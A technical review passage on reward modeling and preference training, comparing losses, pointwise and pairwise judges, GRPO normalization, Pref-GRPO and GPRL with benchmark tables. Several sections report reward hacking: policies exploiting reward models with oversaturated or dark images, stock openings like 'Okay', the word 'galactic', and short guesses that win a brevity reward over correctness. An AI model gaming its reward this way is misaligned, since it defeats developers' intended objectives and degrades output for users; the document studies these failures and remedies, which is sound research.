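The margin loss stays high until the gap between the two responses' rewards exceeds m, the stated strength of the preference. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating the pair m times in the training data.

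| Gap Δ | Stated strength m | Bradley-Terry | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |

With the scaled loss, the gap between two answers' reward scores reflects how strongly people say they prefer an answer as well as how often they prefer it, so it no longer gives the chance that a person will choose that answer. Suppose that in 100 similar pairs, annotators rate the more detailed answer much better 73 times and slightly worse 27 times. The Bradley-Terry loss leads to a gap of about 1, which predicts that people will choose the detailed answer 73% of the time. The scaled loss counts each "much better" judgment three times and each "slightly worse" judgment once. The totals become 219 and 27, which lead to a gap of 2.1 and a prediction of 89%.

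All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers tested them on RewardBench, where a model passes an item if it picks the better of two answers.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
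| Helpfulness ratings, then Bradley-Terry loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then margin loss | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled loss | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotation. The best model of each kind scored about the same, 93.0% and 92.7%, but the test can't reliably detect small differences. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also saved several versions of each model and reported whichever did best on RewardBench. The training data weren't perfectly matched either, since the rating models used two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts and the comparison models used only the pairs left after filtering.

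Stated preference strength made a larger difference. The scaled loss raised the score from 91.5% to 92.7% without earlier training on ratings, and from 92.7% to 93.7% with it. The filtering may be part of the reason, because a Bradley-Terry model learns the gaps between answers from conflicting choices, and the researchers had removed many of those. Putting the most disputed pairs back lowered the best score from 93.7% to 92.7%, so removing them helped the model order answers. But it also left stated strength as the main source of information about gaps.

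Combining the two kinds of training worked only when the ratings came first. A model trained on comparisons and then on helpfulness ratings scored 92.2%, less than a model trained on the ratings alone. Wang and colleagues think this is because Bradley-Terry scores can lie far outside the ratings' range of 0 to 4, so training on ratings begins with very large errors.

### Strength without asking for it

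Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer takes extra effort, and two people may mean different things by "much better". ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, instead ranks each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest, treating faster choices as stronger preferences. It adds an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of exactly 0 to the end of each ranking, then trains the reward model so that its gaps make the whole order probable.

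For two comparisons, let g₁ be the gap for the faster choice and g₂ the gap for the slower one, each measured as the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The probability of the order is

P = [exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1)] × [exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)]

where each 1 comes from the imaginary comparison, since exp(0) = 1. If the gaps are 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower, P is 0.49. If they are the other way round, P falls to 0.22. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how well each gap predicts its own choice. The imaginary comparison also teaches the model which answer should win, since a negative gap would put a real choice below it on the list.

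If annotators report how strongly they prefer one response to another, a developer can infer the order of responses that nobody compared. For example, if an annotator strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B should score above C. This inference assumes that scores can represent the annotators' preferences, so it would mislead a developer whose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

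Kaufmann and colleagues also introduced the Pearson distance correlation, which measures gaps separately from order. It is the correlation, across many pairs of items, between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps. A value of 1 means that the predicted gaps are exactly proportional to the true ones, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about them. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result, so the measure can't show whether an item is acceptable.

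In simulations where about 8% of choices were errors, ResponseRank improved both this correlation and ordering accuracy over Bradley-Terry training. A version given shuffled response times did not show the same gains, so the improvement came from the information in the times. But calculating the correlation exactly requires the true gaps, which nobody knows for real chatbot answers.

### Preferences made from ratings

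Wang and colleagues also derived preferences from the HelpSteer2 ratings by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. They took the model that had scored 93.0% after training on helpfulness ratings and trained it further with the scaled loss, on either these derived preferences or real comparisons. It scored 92.9% with the derived preferences and 93.7% with the real comparisons. This is weak evidence against converting ratings into preferences, because the model had already learned from the same ratings and the derived preferences added no new information.

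Their other test avoids that problem. They used direct preference optimization to train a language model on each kind of preference, starting from a model that had seen neither.

| | Starting model | Trained on converted ratings | Trained on real comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 38.1 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 47.7 | 52.8 |

Training on converted ratings made the model worse on both tests, while training on real comparisons made it better on one and somewhat worse on the other. Converted ratings contain no preference between answers with the same rating, although annotators often had one. People may also apply different criteria when they rate answers than when they compare them, as Bansal and colleagues' annotators sometimes did.

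The result was different when a language model did the judging. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers from 0 to 9, used the scores to make preference pairs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with direct preference optimization. The trained model averaged 43.5 over five benchmarks when the judge had scored each answer alone and 41.5 when it had scored two side by side, up from 34.0 before training. *AIR* suggests that reading two answers at once overloads the judge. This finding concerns AI judges, so it doesn't contradict the one about human annotators.

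Developers can also use ratings to choose which pairs to train on. A pair rated 9 and 6 has the same gap as a pair rated 4 and 1, and each becomes one winner and one loser, but training on the second pair favors an answer rated only 4. In experiments by He and colleagues, pairs trained better policies when the gap was moderate, at 2 or 3 points, and the absolute scores were high, at 8 or more. They describe the score cutoff as a way to ensure that both answers are good. However, two answers that both score at least 8 on this scale can't be 2 points apart, so the cutoff may apply only to the better answer.

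Choosing pairs by these rules, and mixing the model's own answers with those of other models, raised the average by 2.5 points. That figure doesn't separate the effect of high scores from the effects of the gap and the mixture. It still suggests that the answers' absolute scores matter for training, and a developer with only comparisons wouldn't know those scores.

### How training can remove the zero

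Wang and colleagues note that their rating models usually give scores within the HelpSteer2 scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. They recommend such models for filtering data with a fixed cutoff. But scores within the scale aren't necessarily accurate. A model could give a wrong answer a 3 and still pass every RewardBench item, as long as it scored the better answer higher.

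Their most accurate reward model started from ratings but lost this scale. After training with the scaled loss, the researchers extrapolated, moving the model's weights further in the direction that the training had taken them. This raised the RewardBench score to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. Its scores for RewardBench answers then ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. The second stage therefore improved the order of the answers, but zero was no longer a meaningful reference point. A developer who wants both a better order and a meaningful zero has to keep some labels for individual answers in the final stage, as the ordinal reward models with bad, normal and good regions do.

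HelpSteer2-Preference discarded the "Neither response is valid" judgments, and its instructions show what kind of information this removed. In one example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., but the correct time is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on the season. A comparison of these answers has no useful winner, while an annotator can rate both 0.

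The remaining strength labels contain some information about correctness. The instructions told annotators to choose "much better" when only one answer was correct, and "slightly better" only when the answers did not differ in correctness. A "much better" label therefore suggests that the losing answer was incorrect, but a "slightly better" label doesn't show whether both answers were right or both had the same faults.

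### Learning to write critiques from comparisons

Most reward models output a number with no explanation. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained a pointwise model that reads one answer, writes a critique of it and then gives it a score. Their data contained only comparisons, so the model had no human critiques or scores to imitate. They used reinforcement learning instead, with the following steps for each pair:

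1. The model reads the chosen answer alone and writes four critiques, each ending in a score. It then does the same for the rejected answer.
2. A critique of the chosen answer earns 1 point if its score is more than δ above the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected answer earns 1 point if its score is more than δ below the chosen answer's average, and −1 otherwise.
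3. The learning algorithm compares critiques of the same answer and makes the ones that earned more points more probable.

The margin δ is 0 if annotators called the chosen answer "better" and 1 if they called it "much better". The researchers left out pairs with only a slight preference.

Suppose the critiques of the chosen answer end in scores of 8, 8, 7 and 5, averaging 7, and those of the rejected answer end in 8, 6, 6 and 4, averaging 6. If δ is 0, the critique that gave the chosen answer a 5 and the one that gave the rejected answer an 8 each lose a point, while the other six each earn one. If δ is 1, a critique earns a point only if it scores the chosen answer above 7 or the rejected answer below 6, and only three of the eight do.

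A critique gets no extra reward when the gap between the chosen and rejected scores exceeds the margin. Song and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the Bradley-Terry formula, the average of σ(chosen score − rejected score), which always increases with the gap. Under that reward, the model's scores spread further apart until training collapsed. With this method, training was more stable when the target rewarded the correct order and a limited gap than when it kept rewarding larger gaps.

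To compare training targets, the researchers trained several 32-billion-parameter models on the same 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset. They tested the models on RM-Bench, which checks whether a model detects subtle errors and ignores style, and JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, score only | 70.7% | 67.1% |
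| Bradley-Terry, score only | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Pointwise with critiques, before training | 76.8% | 68.9% |
| Pointwise with critiques, after training (IRPM) | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| Pairwise with written reasoning | 84.3% | 71.1% |

Before any training on preferences, the model that wrote out its reasoning already did at least as well as the trained Bradley-Terry model, so part of IRPM's advantage comes from letting the model reason rather than from the new target. An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model separates the two effects more directly. The model averaged 71.6% on the two tests when trained to output scores without critiques, and 74.0% with critiques added. The dataset contained comparisons and no ratings of single answers, so the low result for squared error isn't evidence against human ratings.

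These tests measure how well the scores order answers. IRPM's scores are coarse enough that the two answers in a pair tied 8.2% of the time. Averaging eight scores per answer cut ties to 0.5% and helped raise the 32-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, close to the best pairwise model's 81.8%. The method also doesn't establish whether an answer is acceptable, since it compares scores only within a prompt. The scores are comparable across sets of candidates, as Song and colleagues say, in that an answer's score doesn't change when other answers are added to the list. But a 7 on one prompt could still mean something different from a 7 on another.

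The method also saves time when developers train a policy. With eight answers per prompt, IRPM made eight evaluations, while one pairwise model in the study made 32 comparisons. Policies trained with IRPM's scores answered 54.0% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, up from 47.9% before training. Averaging four scores per answer raised this to 56.6%, slightly higher than the result of training with the best pairwise model.

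### Pointwise and pairwise models on the same data

A pairwise model can look for differences between two answers directly, while a pointwise model has to summarize each answer before any comparison. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for judging computer-generated images of vehicles in driving scenes. The pairwise model picked the better image in 95% of test pairs, and the pointwise model in 91%.

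The researchers generated and labelled the image pairs automatically, without human judges. They knew that their video generator drew worse vehicles when it received a guide image for every second or fourth frame instead of every frame, so they used it to make better and worse versions of the same vehicle and always labelled the better version as the winner. A single score for each image could have reproduced all of these labels, so preference cycles cannot explain the pairwise model's lead.

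The pointwise model's scores also had to lie between 0 and 1. Two scores could therefore differ by at most 1, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the model could never predict a preference with more than 73% confidence. Its loss could never fall below 0.31, even when it ordered every pair correctly. This limit prevented it from representing strong preferences and may have made the order harder to learn, so the 95% and 91% figures don't measure only the effect of seeing two images together.

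The difference was smaller at Meta, where the models were trained on human judgments. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the researchers trained pointwise and pairwise models on the same choices. On pairs where three annotators all agreed, the pairwise models were 1.5 to 2 percentage points more accurate than the pointwise ones.

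| Test | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Generated vehicles (Zhang and colleagues) | 91% | 95% |
| Chat replies with unanimous labels (Nie and colleagues) | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| RM-Bench (Song and colleagues) | 79.6% | 84.3% |
| JudgeBench (Song and colleagues) | 74.6% | 71.1% |
| RewardBench (Wang and colleagues) | 91.5% | 90.0% |

The pairwise model in the last row wrote only the name of the winner. When Wang and colleagues also trained it to imitate annotators' written justifications, its score fell to 88.1%. Reading two answers together thus helps by a few points in some cases, depending on the model and the task.

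At Meta, the age of the training data and the choice of test labels mattered more than the training target. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 chose correctly in 72.5% of comparisons from that period, but in only 56% to 58% of those from the next three batches. Adding new data largely closed the gap. When the researchers tested the models against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, accuracy was only 59% to 62%, and training seemed to have barely improved the models. On pairs with unanimous labels, the same training raised accuracy by about 4 points for pointwise models and 5 to 6 for pairwise ones.

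Nie and colleagues use the pointwise model to guide reinforcement learning and both models to evaluate the result, because a policy that has learned to exploit one model may not exploit the other. However, their most useful warning came from a difference in data. Their twelfth version had a win rate of 70.7% against its predecessor on a reward model for user conversations, but only 43.7% on one for internal conversations. When Meta released it, a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that a policy may have overfitted the reward model.

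The prompt constant also caused problems in their working product. To find prompts on which the chatbot did badly, they first looked for low average scores. But longer conversations received lower scores regardless of difficulty, so they selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. They switched to prompts where the scores of different replies varied widely. This works because the constant doesn't affect the variation. But when selecting training examples, they still keep a prompt's best reply only if its score exceeds a fixed cutoff, which puts long conversations at a disadvantage.

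### Scoring closeness to a reference answer

A developer can give the reward model an example of a good answer instead of leaving the standard to annotators. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built POLAR, which reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate, and scores how close the candidate is to the reference. They call it a policy discriminator because it first learns to tell whether two answers came from the same policy.

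This first stage needs no human judgments. Many language models answer the same prompts, and the researchers take two answers, A₁ and A₂, from one model and an answer B from another. With A₁ as the reference, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

so the model learns to give a higher score to the answer from the same source. In the second stage, people rank three answers to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst:

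loss = −log σ(r(best, second) − r(best, worst))

Closeness now depends on what people care about as well as on who wrote the text.

In tests with human rankings, POLAR received the top answer as a reference and had to choose the better of the next two. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 81.0% of the time on science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model, and 85.5% compared with 57.9% on creative writing. The existing models weren't built to use a reference. The researchers tried adding one to those models' prompts and reported whichever result was better, but that isn't the same as training with one. Versions of POLAR that skipped the first stage also did well on this test, so the reference and the human rankings probably account for much of the lead.

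The first stage mattered more when the researchers used the scores to train a language model and averaged its results on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | Average after training |
|---|---|
| No first stage, no reference | 59.7% |
| No first stage, with reference | 60.8% |
| Both (POLAR) | 63.2% |

The language model started at 56.5%, and imitating the reference answers directly left it at 56.4%, so the references alone don't explain the improvement.

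An explicit reference makes the standard clear, but it doesn't give the scores a fixed zero point, because the two scores in both losses share a prompt and a reference, and the prompt constant still cancels. Closeness to the reference can also differ from quality. If the reference is wrong, an answer that repeats its mistake may score highly, and an answer that improves on it may lose points for being different.

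### What the benchmarks measure

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest, and RewardBench does little to distinguish the best models. In Song and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the highest scores vary greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | About 3,000 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning | 93.8% |
| RM-Bench | 4,000 items with subtle errors and distracting styles | 90.3% |
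| JudgeBench | 350 hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | 78.4% |
| PPE Correctness | 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions | 77.3% |
| PPE Preference | 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena | 68.3% |

Human choices are the hardest to predict, and the model that predicts them best is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that writes no reasoning. That model scored only 66.7% on the questions with checkable solutions, well behind models that reason. Writing out reasoning seems to help more with finding mistakes than with predicting what people like. Noise in the labels must also explain some of the errors on human choices, since Meta's models appeared much less accurate when compared with one annotator's label than with a label three annotators agreed on.

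A benchmark's labels can favor particular models as well. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with a rival, Skywork-Reward, on the hardest part of RewardBench. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on examples labeled by people, but Skywork-Reward led by 11 to 19 points on those labeled by GPT-4, possibly because its training data included GPT-4's judgments.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee a useful training signal either. In a study by He and colleagues, one reward model scored 94.3% on RewardBench and another 84.0%, but the policy trained with the lower-scoring model did 1.4 points better on average. Dou and colleagues found that their 1.8-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models predicted human rankings about equally well, yet a Llama model trained with the larger one averaged 56.3% on the 20 benchmarks, against 52.7% with the smaller one.

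All five benchmarks in the table measure whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. A model gets full credit even if the gap is tiny or both answers are terrible. Researchers could test strength of preference by collecting many votes on each pair and checking whether a score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% majority. They could test acceptability by using pairs like the two wrong times in Singapore and checking whether the model scores both as unacceptable.

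## How scores and comparisons behave when a model is trained on them

Many developers now train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works with any reward, including the scores of a pointwise reward model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and each answer i gets a reward r(i). The algorithm then turns the reward into an advantage:

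A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that subtracting the group's mean, which estimates how well the policy does on the prompt, shows which answers were better than usual, and that dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts with different reward ranges on the same scale.

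If a developer multiplies every score in a group by 2 and adds 100, normalization undoes both changes. Subtracting the group mean removes the 100, as it would any constant added to every score for a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the 2, because doubling the scores doubles both their deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores remain.

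| Scores of four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.700, 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |

The first two groups give exactly the same training signal, although the gaps between scores are 300 times as large in one as in the other. An answer that scores 0.7 becomes more probable in the first group and less probable in the second. The reward model scored each answer separately, but the algorithm uses the score only to compare the answer with others in its group.

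### When small gaps are noise

Magnifying small gaps does no harm if they are real. A policy that already writes good answers can only improve through small differences, so training would stall without them. Magnifying the gaps does harm when they are mostly reward model errors. *ArenaRL* (2026) argues that this happens late in the training of text agents, because their answers become so similar that the judge can no longer tell them apart and the division turns the judge's noise into the main signal.

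*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes how such errors can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose one answer in a group of eight has a true quality one standard deviation above the group's mean. If the reward model's errors are independent, normally distributed, and as large as the spread in true quality, the answer gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time. If the errors are ten times that spread, this falls to 54%, but the advantages are just as large.

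In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), researchers trained language models to recommend items and rewarded each recommendation by the share of people who had named that item. If only one list in a group scored a hit, an item named by one person in 40 received the same advantage as one named by all 40. One model's training broke down after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its output, so they describe the fortyfold magnification as a worst case.

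A shrinking spread of scores isn't always a bad sign. In an image-editing experiment in *Think Before You Score*, the spread within groups fell by 50.5% over 300 steps with one reward model and by 14.9% with another, but the two trained editors performed almost equally well.

The simplest remedy is to skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the second row of the table would then run from −0.0015 to 0.0015, and those in the first from −0.45 to 0.45. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives how the division weights different prompts when rewards are 1 and 0. If a policy succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a prompt, GRPO weights a small improvement on that prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)). An improvement at a success rate of 99% therefore counts about five times as much as one at 50%, whereas Dr. GRPO weights them equally.

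Developers have a particular reason to preserve the size of the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores. A gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference on any prompt, even though the zero point differs between prompts. Dividing the scores by each group's standard deviation discards information about gap size that the comparisons supplied.

### Pref-GRPO and illusory advantage

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the magnified gaps an "illusory advantage" and blame the gaps for a failure they saw in image generators. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. With HPSv2, a pointwise model, as the reward, the scores kept rising, but the images became oversaturated after about 160 steps. With UnifiedReward, another pointwise model, the images grew unnaturally dark.

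Their method replaces the scores with comparisons. A pairwise model compares every two images in the group, and the reward for image i is its win rate:

w(i) = (number of other images it beats) / (G − 1)

An image that beats five of its seven rivals gets a win rate of 5/7, or about 0.71. As a control, the researchers also computed win rates from UnifiedReward's scores, counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. The two benchmarks below test whether images match their prompts. For UniGenBench, which the researchers built, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the details of each image, and its verdicts matched the majority view of five people in 83% of a sample of 400.

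| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 |

Pref-GRPO beat training on pointwise scores by 5.8 points on UniGenBench, with gains of about 12 points on rendering text and on logical reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that switching from scores to relative preferences was the key to stability. Their pictures partly support this, since the dark style largely disappeared in the control. But the control accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points. The other 5.1 came with a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, which may simply be better at judging images.

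The last column is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. If training on UnifiedReward's scores had made the policy exploit that model, we would expect the policy to get higher UnifiedReward scores than the others, but it scored lower than both policies trained on win rates.

### Normalizing the win rates

Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, but of the win rates instead of the scores. Suppose the pairwise model ranks the four answers that scored 0.700 to 0.703 in the same order as their scores. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before.

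Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1, which gives a larger standard deviation. Dividing by each group's standard deviation removes this difference, since the advantages in every group then have a standard deviation of 1. With eight images and a consistent ranking, the best image always gets an advantage of 1.53, whether it is far better than the rest or barely distinguishable from them.

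A judge that has learned nothing can also produce a wide spread of win rates. Suppose a pairwise model always picks the second of two images, and the program always shows the lower-numbered image first. In a group of eight, image 8 then wins all its comparisons, image 1 loses all of them, and the win rates are spread evenly between them. A judge that picks at random produces a narrower spread, typically about 0.19 instead of 0.33, but the division enlarges it again.

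*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that language models' preference for an answer based on where it appears is strongest when two answers are close in quality. People often decline to choose in such cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% in votes between pairs of language models, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. A pairwise model that must choose a winner turns those ties into wins and losses.

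So win rates don't remove the illusory advantage, and the benefit in the control probably comes from something else. Win rates ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If one image in a group of eight gets an unusually high score, perhaps for a dark style that the reward model overrates, its advantage can reach 2.65. With win rates, its advantage can't exceed 1.53 if the ranking is consistent. Wang and colleagues also reversed a random 10% of the pairwise verdicts and lost only 1.5 points on UniGenBench, so the method tolerates scattered errors. A shared bias towards one style differs from scattered errors because it pushes in the same direction in every group.

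A developer could avoid the problem by using each answer's average chance of winning as its reward and leaving out the division. Four nearly equal answers would then have rewards near 0.5 and advantages near zero. This requires a judge that reports well-calibrated probabilities instead of only a verdict.

Even without the division, a policy can exploit a reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for counseling and creative writing with Bradley-Terry scores, subtracting the group's mean but not dividing. The scores rose throughout training, but quality on a separate counseling test peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, and quality on a writing test fell from 58.9 to 54.8. About 60% of the counseling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the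 word "galactic".

Their remedy kept the scores. Every five steps, another language model looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and a judge subtracted half a point from any answer that showed one. The final results rose to 3.80 and 60.5. In this case the problem came from what the reward model had learned to favor, not from the division.

### Separate advantages for several axes

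*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GPRL, a method meant to stop a policy from exploiting one quality at the expense of others. GPRL uses the general preference model, which gives each answer a vector instead of a score. It divides the vector into three pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a separate axis of comparison. After training, the axes corresponded roughly to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity and accuracy against fluency.

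For each axis, the algorithm averages an answer's comparisons with the rest of the group, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then adds the three results:

A(i) = A₁(i) + A₂(i) + A₃(i)

The formula allows a different weight for each axis, but in the main experiments all the weights started at 1.

The researchers present a proof that this structure resists exploitation. Suppose a balanced answer has an advantage of 0.5 on each of three axes, for a total of 1.5. A padded answer has 2.0 on the axis that rewards length and −0.5 on each of the other two, for a total of 1.0, so training favors the balanced answer. But if the padded answer had 0 on the other two axes, its total would be 2.0 and training would favor it.

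The proof assumes that the exploiting answer's combined losses on the other axes exceed its gain on the exploited one. In the first case, the losses are 1 + 1 = 2 and the gain is 1.5. In the second, the losses are only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This assumption restates the conclusion, because the exploiting answer's sum is lower exactly when its losses exceed its gain. The property is also not specific to vectors, since a single score that gave the same losses the same weight would also rank the balanced answer first.

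Normalizing each axis separately limits how much one axis can contribute, to 2.65 for any answer in a group of eight. But it can also create an illusory advantage on each axis. If the answers hardly differ in accuracy, normalization makes those tiny differences count as much as large differences in length. Umer and colleagues suspect this effect made six axes do slightly worse than three.

They also added a controller that measures how much of the variation between answers comes from each axis. When one axis's share grows well above its starting level, the controller lowers that axis's weight and raises the KL penalty. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 after three passes through the training data.

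| Reward | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores with GRPO | 41.9% |
| One axis | 44.2% |
| Three axes, normalized together | 52.3% |
| Three axes, normalized separately, no controller | 52.8% |
| Three axes, normalized separately, with controller (GPRL) | 56.5% |
| Six axes, normalized separately, with controller | 55.7% |

GPRL's answers were also 15% shorter than those of the policy trained on Bradley-Terry scores. GPRL scored higher on three other tests by smaller margins, for example 8.33 against 7.69 on MT-Bench. Language models judged the answers, and the reward models were all trained on one dataset.

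Most of the improvement came from adding axes. The ability to represent preference cycles doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain, because the one-axis version can already represent a cycle with a single pair of numbers, yet it did little better than ordinary scores.

The axes alone didn't prevent exploitation either. Without the controller, the win rate fell from 55.9% after two passes to 47.8% after five, while with it the rate stayed near 56%. It isn't clear why the controller mattered so early. After three passes without it, the measured imbalance was only 0.11, and the controller is supposed to act above 0.2, although the imbalance may have been higher between measurements.

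A related method, MO-GRPO, has failed at the same task. It normalizes each reward separately and adds the results, as GPRL does with its axes. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) used it to train models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. They report that the policy still optimized the easier reward at the expense of correctness. A short guess earns the brevity reward every time, while careful reasoning earns the correctness reward only some of the time, so guessing is the more reliable way to earn reward.

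Training was more successful when brevity earned credit only if the answer was correct. One model then solved 58.1% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were simply added. This works because the reward puts correctness first by design, whereas GPRL's learned axes have no order of priority.

### The cost of comparing and the order of the answers

Comparing every pair requires many judgments when groups are large. *Think Before You Score* trained three image generators with groups of 24, which required 24 scores per prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 276 judgments, or 552 if the judge saw each pair in both orders.

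In practice the extra time can be modest, because many comparisons can run at once. In Wang and colleagues' tests, switching from scores to win rates raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of 8, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. Their request counts match one judgment per pair, so these times don't include judging each pair again in reverse order.

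That check would have been worthwhile for the judges in *Think Before You Score*. The researchers showed three general-purpose models the same pairs of images in both orders and counted how often the models switched their preference.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |

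When swapping the order of the images changes a model's verdict, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as half correct in the average. On the remaining pairs, the largest model was right about 71% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B about 53%. Random guessing would produce a different verdict after a swap half the time, so the order influenced Qwen3.5-9B at least as much as the images did.

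Judges of text vary just as widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A newer or better-known model can still be sensitive to order. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts on one set of summaries and 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's, and Haiku nearly always favored the second position.

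Models trained specifically to compare sometimes do better. In *AesRM* (2026), reversing the order changed one such model's choice on 10% of the image or video pairs in one test and 30% in another. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomizes the order during training, which turns a consistent bias into noise that partly averages out. Judging each pair in both orders and counting contradictions as ties removes the bias more thoroughly, but requires twice as many judgments.

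Pointwise judges avoid this problem but have a similar one when they score an answer against a list of criteria, because the order of the criteria can affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the list changed which answer ranked first on 21% to 38% of prompts, even for the judge with the least bias.

Pointwise scores also tie more often than direct comparisons. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave the same score to both answers in 59.8% of pairs but called only 3.9% of them ties when it compared them directly. When the scores tied but one answer was better, direct comparison identified the better answer 78.5% of the time. Training can reduce ties. The image reward model in *Think Before You Score* tied on 41% to 57% of pairs before training and 12% to 21% after.

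That model scores one image at a time but learned partly from comparisons, with a limited-gap reward like the one in IRPM. Training FLUX.1-dev on the model's scores raised its GenEval result from 66 to 73, while Pref-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's result by 7.6 points. The setups differ too much for a close comparison, but pointwise scores can clearly support this kind of training.

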